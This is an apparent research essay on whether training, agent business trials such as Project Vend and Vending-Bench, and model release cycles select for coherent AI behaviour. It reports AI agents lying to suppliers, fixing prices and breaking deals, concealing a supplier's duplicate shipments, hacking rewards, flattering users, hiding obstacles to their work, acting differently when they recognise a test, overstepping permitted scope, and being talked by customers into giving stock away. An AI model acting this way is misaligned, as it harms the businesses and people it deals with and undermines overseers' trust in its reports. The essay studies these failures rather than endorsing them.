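In a reply to critics of the *Hot Mess* paper, Sohl-Dickstein argued that the leading laboratories work very hard to reduce their models' total error but put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides between consistent and inconsistent mistakes. The critics answer that laboratories are trying to build agents that can work on hard problems for a long time, and that this training rewards coherence because an agent solving a new problem in many steps has to build on its own earlier conclusions. One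 commenter added that a model that chose a different goal on every attempt would probably also lose track of its goal from day to day, and so fail at tasks that take several days.

Sohl-Dickstein and the critics are mostly talking about different quantities. Sohl-Dickstein means how failures vary between attempts, while the critics mean what an agent needs to succeed within one attempt. Training could greatly improve what an agent needs to succeed within one attempt without having any particular effect on how its failures vary between attempts.

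Sohl-Dickstein is right about the reward itself, since the two coding agents described earlier, one with fixed failures and one with random ones, would earn the same average score. But GRPO affects them differently. If an agent always fails a test, all its attempts get the same score, so the test provides no signal. If it fails only sometimes, each update can reinforce the successes. Training should therefore remove inconsistent failures first.

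For example, suppose a model never passes 40 of its 100 tests and passes each of the other 60 half the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.21. If training raises the pass rate on those 60 tests to 90% and doesn't change the rest, error-incoherence falls to 0.12. The drop is smaller if the model also starts to pass some of the 40 hard tests, because occasional passes add variation.

R1-Zero's results suggest that a lot of variation can remain after training. By the end of its training, the model solved 77.9% of problems from a difficult mathematics competition on a single attempt, up from 15.6% at the start. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Voting removed about 40% of the remaining errors, which was possible only because those errors varied between attempts. The model's answers also became much longer during training, and Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence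 tends to be higher for longer reasoning.

The critics' claim is better supported for contradictions within a task. *LiteResearcher* (2026) trained a small model to do research that requires many searches. The model's score on the text questions of GAIA, a test of multi-step problem solving, rose from 28.2% to 71.3%, and reinforcement learning accounted for 15.7 points of that gain. The project also dropped any training example in which an agent repeated the same tool call more than three times, so it selected directly against one obvious form of unproductive repetition. But better searching or reading could also have raised the score, and the project did not measure consistency separately.

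Developers also improve coherence by redesigning the system around the model. DeepSeek's previous model discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to work out again where it was in the task. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the full record of its reasoning when it uses tools. The critics are surely right that companies put effort into coherence, although this change didn't involve selection.

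However, R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, and still did so after 10,400 updates. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so mixing languages did not lower it. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, so selection on correct answers alone might have favoured some mixing. The inconsistency is mild, but the case is informative because DeepSeek measured it and accepted slightly lower performance to reduce it.

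Training can also make a model less coherent. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. They chose questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain a contradiction. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with extra training on a narrow subject gave about 1.1 to 2.3 times as many. When asked who it was, a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of itself, while the original model always gave the same one.

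The two least consistent of these models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so general damage may explain part of the result. In a few trials with milder versions, mixing ordinary data into the training restored the original consistency. Adding reasoning to the training examples helped only partly. These results suggest that rewarding one narrow thing can make a model less coherent, and that broad training helps preserve coherence.

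Graham and colleagues also report that, on Hägele and colleagues' data, most conventional measures of consistency support the opposite conclusion from error-incoherence about how consistency changes as models grow. The critics therefore seem closer to the truth about contradictions that ruin long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein's doubt about the pressure on laboratories' models still holds for differences between separate attempts and for contradictions that don't affect the result.

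### Rewarding consistency itself

Contradictions between attempts don't show up when each attempt is scored separately, so a developer who wants to remove them has to score sets of answers together. Andrews proposes doing this with the economists' tests. A program would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices and calculate the CCEI. Training would then minimise the usual loss plus a penalty of 1 minus the CCEI. For stated probabilities, the penalty would be the largest guaranteed profit from betting against the model. Neither penalty needs a human rating or a correct answer, so a developer could generate as many problems as it liked.

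The proposal doesn't include a training experiment, but related work suggests that such penalties can act quickly. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a similar penalty combined with a reward for accuracy almost eliminated the profit that could be made from some of a small model's contradictory answers. Andrews cites several other successes, including that of Kim and colleagues (2026), who reduced one kind of inconsistency in models' predictions by training on a measure of self-consistency.

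Consistency can also improve without a penalty for inconsistency. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts contradicted each other less. This supports the critics, at least where a contradiction implies that one of the answers is wrong. It is weaker evidence about preferences, where two answers may conflict without either being wrong.

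Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, argue that Andrews's proposed penalty could interfere with the rest of training, that someone has to choose its weight, and that CCEI scores depend heavily on the design of the test. They put consistency into the training data instead. They generated purchase records for 50,000 perfectly consistent artificial shoppers and trained an existing forecasting model on 40,000 of them for 5,000 steps. They then tested its predictions of the choices 154 real people made in an experiment. Its error was 31% lower than before this training when predicting one choice ahead, and 17–18% lower over longer periods.

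Only 20 of the 154 people were perfectly consistent, so consistent examples helped the model predict even inconsistent people's choices. The experiment shows that a model can learn the structure of consistent choice in a few thousand steps. It doesn't show that the model would then choose consistently, because the model only predicted other people's choices.

A consistency score can also be the wrong target, because a model can satisfy it by following a simple fixed rule. DeepSeek had a related problem with R1. Training too long on rewards from a model built to predict human preferences encouraged reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better work. DeepSeek could have used these rewards for more steps, but that would have made R1 worse, so it used them only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

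### Systems with countable generations

Some systems search for improvements automatically by generating variants, testing them and building on the best, so we can count their generations. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to a program, and the system keeps the successful ones. OpenAI used a similar principle on a much larger scale in September 2026. According to Lo and Zhao, about 10,000 agents explored different approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, shared what they found, and reached a solution in about 88 hours. Both systems select programs or ideas, but the models that propose them stay the same, so even a very long search would not make those models more coherent.

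The Darwin Gödel Machine selects among agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that controls how it works, which the agent rewrites. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as maintaining an archive of coding agents and keeping the rewrites that improve task performance. The system uses performance on software engineering as a stand-in for the ability to improve itself, so it favors coherence only if coherence helps an agent write better software.

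Srikanth and colleagues give fuller figures for their system, AIDE². An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent, which then works on engineering problems within a fixed budget. The system grades the result on data the inner agent cannot access, and keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. In eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent the company's staff had developed over two years. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

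The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. If all 100 agents had been equally good and their grades differed only by luck, the third agent would have had a one in three chance of being the best so far, the fourth a one in four chance, and so on. The rule would have accepted about four rewrites on average (slightly fewer in practice, since some proposals crashed and got no grade). Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky grade can make a worse agent the starting point for later rewrites. Better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks, where the final agent also beat the original and equalled or exceeded the human-designed agent.

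Two of their results are close to measures of coherence, though they did not measure coherence itself. On a weather-forecasting problem, two of the evolved agents found nearly the same improvement in each of three attempts, while the results of the original agent and the human-designed one varied widely. The search had made the evolved agents more consistent on that problem, although only average performance counted towards their grades. The rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks also fell, from 55% to 32%. That comparison used 38 cases, so the difference is only about twice its standard error.

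This run therefore had at most seven effective generations of selection for coherence, and possibly none. The underlying language model never changed, so the search could improve coherence only by changing the surrounding code. It made some relevant changes. The final agent works from short summaries instead of its full history, and when errors become frequent, it gets reminders of recent ones.

It also has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on past runs, it never changed a choice. The rule survived because it did no measurable harm, and a harmless inconsistency could survive for the same reason.

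## Field trials: AI agents that run shops and trade

Trials in which AI agents buy and sell give a more direct idea of what incoherence costs a business than training does, because developers decide what training rewards, while business rewards whatever makes money. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, has run many of these trials.

### A shop that lost money

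Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that the company set up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices, ordered supplies and answered customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop. The shop's history was too long for the model to process at once, so it kept notes.

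The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into handing out numerous discount codes, which many other customers then used to lower the prices they had been quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. A joke request for a tungsten cube had started a craze for them. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and its largest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also ignored easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

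Most of this was gullibility or poor research, which can cost even a perfectly consistent agent money. The discount codes are a better example of incoherence. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Going back on a decision like that can be expensive. If an item costs the shop 60 cents for every dollar of its list price, giving 99% of customers 25% off cuts the average profit from 40 cents to about 15. Anthropic didn't publish how much the codes cost the shop, but the shop lost money overall.

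### Repair instead of replacement

Anthropic responded with a second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), that improved the setup and used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser for comparing prices, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, and Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes.

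Claudius also got a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. Better prompts also helped to reduce discounts, and customers had grown tired of asking for them. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the entire price. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so they had many of the same weaknesses, and they sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its manager.

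The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes how the store went from heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 to consistent weekly profits starting in October.

Determined customers could still exploit the shop. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, and Claudius then announced that an employee had become chief executive. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that this shop went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. This fits the earlier argument that patches work much less well against people trying to get around them.

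Anthropic responded to the first shop's losses by changing the instructions and tools around the models. It switched to newer Claude models as they became available, but did not train any of them specifically to run a shop. As far as the published record shows, the shop contributed no effective generations of selection to the models themselves. With the new instructions and tools, the same weaknesses lost less money, which reduced the pressure to remove them.

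Losses sometimes lead an owner to drop a model. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by the co-founder of Andon Labs, describes a café in Stockholm that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro managed. Gemini lost about 6,000 in a few months (Petersson did not name the currency) and once agreed to a 99% discount. Andon Labs replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was harder to manipulate and seemed to do better, although Gemini had also faced unusual demand after newspapers covered the opening.

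In that case a buyer did select between models, partly because of gullibility, but the only direct effect was that one café changed models. Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco run by Claude, which Slashdot described in September 2026 as losing money fast. An experimenter may keep an unprofitable agent in business for as long as it is interesting.

### A simulated year of business

Real shops are slow and expensive to run, so Andon Labs also uses simulations. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first, a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with a model's working memory filling up, so lack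 of memory was probably not the main cause.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Its only score is its final bank balance. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks a vending machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

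The table gives average final balances for successive models in three lineages, taken from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Lineage | Average final balance, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | $8,018 (4.6), $10,937 (4.7), $11,182 (5), $9,235 (5.5) |
| GPT | $7,524 (5.5), $9,619 (5.6 Sol), $14,428 (6 Sol) |
| Grok | $35 (4.3), $3,887 (4.5), $9,047 (4.6), $10,537 (4.7) |

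GPT-6 Astra, a larger model in the same series as GPT-6 Sol, had the highest score in September 2026, at $15,515. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by the research group Epoch AI. Astra costs $810 a run, against $104 for Sol. After paying for the model, an owner would earn only about $380 more with Astra than with Sol.

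Andon Labs found that the best models work at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of deterioration. They also all buy cheaply, either by bargaining hard or by finding better suppliers. Petersson said in the 2026 talk that the company moved on to a café because real vending machines had become too easy for the models. This suggests that long-term coherence is no longer the best models' main obstacle in this kind of business. If they are all steady for a whole year, there is little variation in steadiness left for selection to act on.

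The leading score has also risen by about $822 a month. A 5% advantage on a $10,000 balance is worth $500, about as much as the leading score rises in 18 days.

However, newer models are not always steadier. Claude Opus 4.8, which is missing from the table, did much worse than Opus 4.7. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

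Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 because of its long reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its history more than twice as often and probably lost more of it. It did much better at a lower setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7. Another possible cause, according to Petersson, is that Anthropic had removed a part of post-training meant to teach business skills. If so, this is an example of failed transmission, since the newer model lost a profitable trait because the developer changed the training.

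### Cartels and broken agreements

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. Customers mostly buy whatever is cheapest, which gives the agents a reason to agree on prices and then undercut each other.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Fable 5 finished behind both rivals, but five games are too few to tell whether its inconsistency was the reason.

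In a round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it lowered its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026).

Sol's price broke its promise, but both served the same goal. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three agents keep the agreement, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65 a day. By charging one cent less, Sol sells all 300 and makes $192 a day until the others respond. An agent that pursued only profit would do the same, so an agent can break its word and still be coherent.

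The balances below come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, and the numbers of broken agreements come from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

| Agent | Final balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

The agent that broke the fewest agreements earned the least, but the one that broke by far the most did not win. Kimi K3 may simply have been worse at business.

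The pattern is even less clear in later models. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when running a machine alone, but its refusal to collude cannot explain that drop, because there was nobody to collude with. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and it lied to suppliers and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the highest score of all when running a machine alone.

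Profit therefore doesn't consistently reward either honesty or dishonesty. Training on arena profits would probably favour buying cheaply and undercutting competitors at the right time. It would make an agent's goals more consistent where inconsistency reduces profit, but it could easily make the agent's promises less reliable.

### Losses that nobody notices

When one agent gains at another's expense, the effect on selection depends partly on whether the loser finds out. In one simulated year, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, after the supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that the first one charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. If the second supplier could have charged $1.35, the lie cost it 35 cents per soda, or 26%, but it would not see this loss in its accounts, which would show only a new customer.

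These suppliers are simulated, but a real wholesaler that let an AI agent negotiate would have the same problem, because each price would look plausible and the owner would have no second negotiation to compare it with. An agent can also hide a loss on purpose. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of concealing duplicate shipments into its notes, so a supplier that sent the same goods twice might never learn of its mistake.

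Selection can be much weaker when owners don't notice their losses. Suppose a weakness in one agent would give a more coherent rival a 2% advantage per round if every owner knew about it, where a round is one decision by each owner to renew or switch. If only one owner in twenty finds out and acts on it, the advantage falls to 0.1%. The time the rival needs to grow from 1 in 100 agents to half of them rises from about 230 rounds to about 4,600. If nobody finds out, and the loss is too small to affect the owner's overall results, there is no selection against the weakness.

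An AI agent can lose its owner money in ways that don't appear even in careful accounts. Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the Stockholm café's opening hours. The agent analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were the best ones because the café had made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. This was a mistake in reasoning rather than a conflict between goals, and Andon Labs discovered it only because it asked about the hours.

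Owners are more likely to react to a large total loss, as Andon Labs did with Gemini. Project Vend's losses were also unusually visible because the customers were the developer's own staff, who were looking for faults. An ordinary business with a profitable agent would have much less reason to check whether the agent contradicts itself.

### Too few runs to detect a small cost

Vending-Bench 2 averages only five or six runs per model, and the results vary a lot. Suppose final balances average $10,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000, and some inconsistency loses the agent 5%, or $500. Distinguishing that loss from luck by the two-standard-error rule would take about 128 runs with the inconsistency and 128 without it. At $476 per run, the price for Opus 5.5, the test would cost about $122,000. These trials can therefore reveal an agent that collapses halfway through the year, but they are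 a poor way to measure the small losses that matter in the selection formulas.

Real-money trials are smaller still. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines, with total sales of just over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

A short trial can also reward the wrong behaviour. In late November 2026, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, but sold nothing. Individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of about $203. Selection on these results would favour the agent that did the least. New businesses often lose money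 in their first few days, so a longer trial might well have produced a different ranking.

Agents in simulations may also realise they are in one. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model in November 2026, came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model remembered the research paper about the test. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trick, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low score may therefore reflect suspicion as well as business ability, and it is hard to say how the model would treat real suppliers.

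Andon Labs is trying to avoid both problems by copying real businesses. It takes the full history of a shop or radio station up to some moment, then simulates what happens next, as many times as it likes. Petersson reports that agents in these simulations are much less likely to suspect they are in one, at least for the first few turns.

In one test, Andon Labs gave each model the same listener's request to a radio station 25 times. The listener wanted a song associated with Nazi marches. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused, while Grok 4.3 played it more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash played it in about half of the trials, sometimes after reasoning that the song's history required great care. Repeating a request comes much closer to measuring incoherence in a working business than checking its bank balance does, because only the agent's choice varies between trials. The same method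 could show how often an agent running a shop ends a discount and then brings it back, and how much that costs the shop.

None of these trials copies the winners. Andon Labs chooses which models to enter next, usually because a developer has just released them. The results did not change the number of customers or descendants of either GPT-6 Sol, which won three arena games, or Opus 5.5, which came second overall.

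## Release and usage records: how many generations there have been

When a developer releases a new model and retires an old one, it copies the winning model, so each release can be a round of selection. The main developers publish release and retirement dates, so these rounds can be counted.

### Seventy-one releases

The count below covers general-purpose language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered to other companies for use in their software. It excludes image, audio and video models, versions made only for coding or cybersecurity, and models with public weights. It also excludes previews, except for three Gemini 3 models that stayed in preview. Models that one company released on the same day count as one release. The dates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from endoflife.date's public lists of Claude and OpenAI models. Google's dates come from its developer changelog and, for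 November 2026, from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google's first entry is PaLM 2, which Google Cloud dates to May 2023.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 2025 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 9 | 12 | 10 | 31 |
| All years | 22 | 28 | 21 | 71 |

These 71 releases contained 94 models. Counting OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 and Google's BERT, T5, LaMDA and PaLM, which came out between 2018 and 2022, would add seven more. They matter little here because few people used them for multi-step work.

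In 2026, each company released something every 28 to 38 days on average. Many of these releases added a different model size instead of replacing an existing model. Within a single product line, such as Claude Opus or Google's Flash models, a successor arrived about every two months. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI took eight months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo and another six to get to GPT-4o.

The count also misses updates that keep a model's name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents one such update to both models in October 2026, two weeks after their release.

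### How models leave service

| Model | Released | Left service, or due to leave | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 months |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 14 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks |
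| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 2026 | 9 weeks |

Claude models from 2023 and early 2024 lasted 15 to 25 months. Those released since October 2024 that Anthropic has already retired lasted 12 to 16 months. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers got a different model without changing their software.

Anthropic and OpenAI retire models mostly because of their age, rather than dropping the worst ones first, which would be a form of selection. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, retiring old models frees capacity for new ones. OpenAI's reasons, given in *Deprecation notice*, a message it sent to customers in 2026, were to improve reliability and simplify the choice between models. Retiring every model after about a year would remove the coherent models along with the rest.

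One exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic kept available to paying subscribers after formally retiring it, partly because users valued its character. Users also campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign was itself a sign of how well the model had learned to cater to people's preferences. Users didn't defend either model on the grounds that it contradicted itself less than its successors.

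So most of the selection must happen earlier, when a developer decides which candidate to release.

### What developers reject

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the tests the company ran before its main release in September 2026. The alignment tests cover whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users about its code or a broken search tool, and how it behaves in realistic work settings. Other tests check whether the model invents facts and whether it can be manipulated. None of the alignment headings mentions whether the model's choices are consistent with one another.

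Coherence probably still affects the decision through tests of ability. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An agent that kept undoing its own work would be slower and fail more often, so a developer comparing candidates on such tests would tend to reject it. But the scores also depend on vision, knowledge and speed, and coherence may account for only a small part of the difference.

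Developers can change a trait quickly when they measure it. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If the result holds outside the test, a single release made a change that would take dozens of rounds at a 10% advantage, according to the catch-up formula.

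OpenAI then rejected a model over similar behaviour. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. The model was probably better than its predecessor in other ways. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

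The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a developer giving up capability because of a model's behaviour. The selection was strong, since a candidate that might have handled many millions of tasks got no customers. But the developer was selecting against deception and overreach, and a dishonest agent can still be coherent, as GPT-5.6 Sol's broken price agreement illustrated. If Astra was like that, rejecting it removed a coherent model, but the published descriptions fit an erratic model about equally well.

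Cybersecurity concerns can also delay a release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, possibly the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model for that reason. Each additional requirement leaves developers less room to select for coherence. If only two of ten candidates are safe enough to release, the most coherent of the ten will usually be among the eight that fail.

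In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's tests failed to stop a bad update to GPT-4o. Within days of its release on 25 April, users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas and encouraging whatever they already believed. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which appeared to have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

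A model that agrees with everyone contradicts itself across conversations. It tells one user that a business plan is brilliant and tells the next that the rival plan is. Each user sees only their own conversation and gives it a good rating. Selection on users' ratings can therefore make a model less coherent, even if each conversation makes sense. The correction was fast because the flattery was so obvious that people mocked it publicly. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

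### What one model passes on to the next

A developer can choose a coherent model and still lose that coherence in the next one, because how much carries over depends on how the developer builds the successor. Claude Opus 4.8 may be an example. It did worse than Opus 4.7 in business simulations, and Anthropic had reportedly removed some training in business skills.

A new model inherits an old model's habits most directly when developers continue training from the same weights. The new round of post-training then starts with all of those habits, although it can overwrite them. Developers of closed models rarely say which new models start this way, and version numbers are a poor guide. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra could in principle have started from GPT-6 Astra, from the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or from a new training run.

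Descent is easier to trace on Hugging Face, a website where people share models with public weights and often state which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these statements to build family trees from 1.86 million models. Models in the same family had more similar descriptions and metadata (such as licences and languages) than unrelated models did, as one would expect if traits carry over.

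However, two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. If adaptation only introduced random copying errors, siblings would differ from each other more than from their parent, because each would have its own errors. The people who adapt these models apparently make many of the same changes. For instance, models that supported several languages tended to have descendants listed only for English. Models do inherit traits from their parents, but deliberate changes can outweigh that inheritance within one generation.

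The study did not measure behaviour, so it gives no figure for how well coherence carries over from a model to its successor. A licence can also change with one edit to a web page, while a model's tendency to contradict itself may be spread over billions of weights. The finding is still a reason not to treat a successor as a slightly altered copy.

Distillation can pass on unintended traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. This training raised how often the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different original models.

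A quirk in how a model makes choices might pass between models in the same way, whether or not it is useful. Transmission would then be stronger within a company, where models often share an ancestor, than between companies. Ordinary distillation, in which the student copies what the teacher's answers express, can also work across companies. Both kinds of transmission can happen without the developer knowing that the trait exists.

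A third route is reusing methods and training data. If a developer trains a new model with the tasks and scoring that made an earlier one coherent, the new model can learn the same habits from scratch. This works less well when the new model is much more capable or does different work, because the old tasks may no longer expose its contradictions.

GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, allowing a rare comparison between two large models from one series. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had stopped them from doing the work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this blocker deception. Extra instructions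 in OpenAI's coding product reduced the problem substantially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, drew attention to the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

Most of the measured traits therefore persisted from one model to its successor, while at least one got worse. This is consistent with fairly high transmission but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI trains each model to do well on much the same tests, and two models can be alike because the company selected for the same thing twice. The awareness of testing adds some doubt, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

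GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that transmission of traits between generations is lower. OpenAI had just released a model that never exceeded its authority in the company's own test, but a candidate to replace it a few weeks later did so often enough that OpenAI did not release it. The two results may come from different tests. Even so, a trait that OpenAI had measured and deliberately trained did not reliably carry over to the next model, and coherence, which gets less attention, may well be less stable.

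### From releases to effective generations

Most of the 71 releases do not count as effective generations.

Parallel releases are the easiest to remove from a count of generations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within about two weeks, but they count as one generation because they are three sizes of model for different customers. The longest line of successors at each company contains 15 successions at Anthropic (from Claude 1.0 to Opus 5.5), 14 at OpenAI (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6.2) and 11 at Google (from PaLM 2 to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, mostly through the Flash models). Counting GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would add three to OpenAI's line. The companies' totals shouldn't be added together, because a succession at Google doesn't affect Claude's coherence unless Anthropic copies the method.

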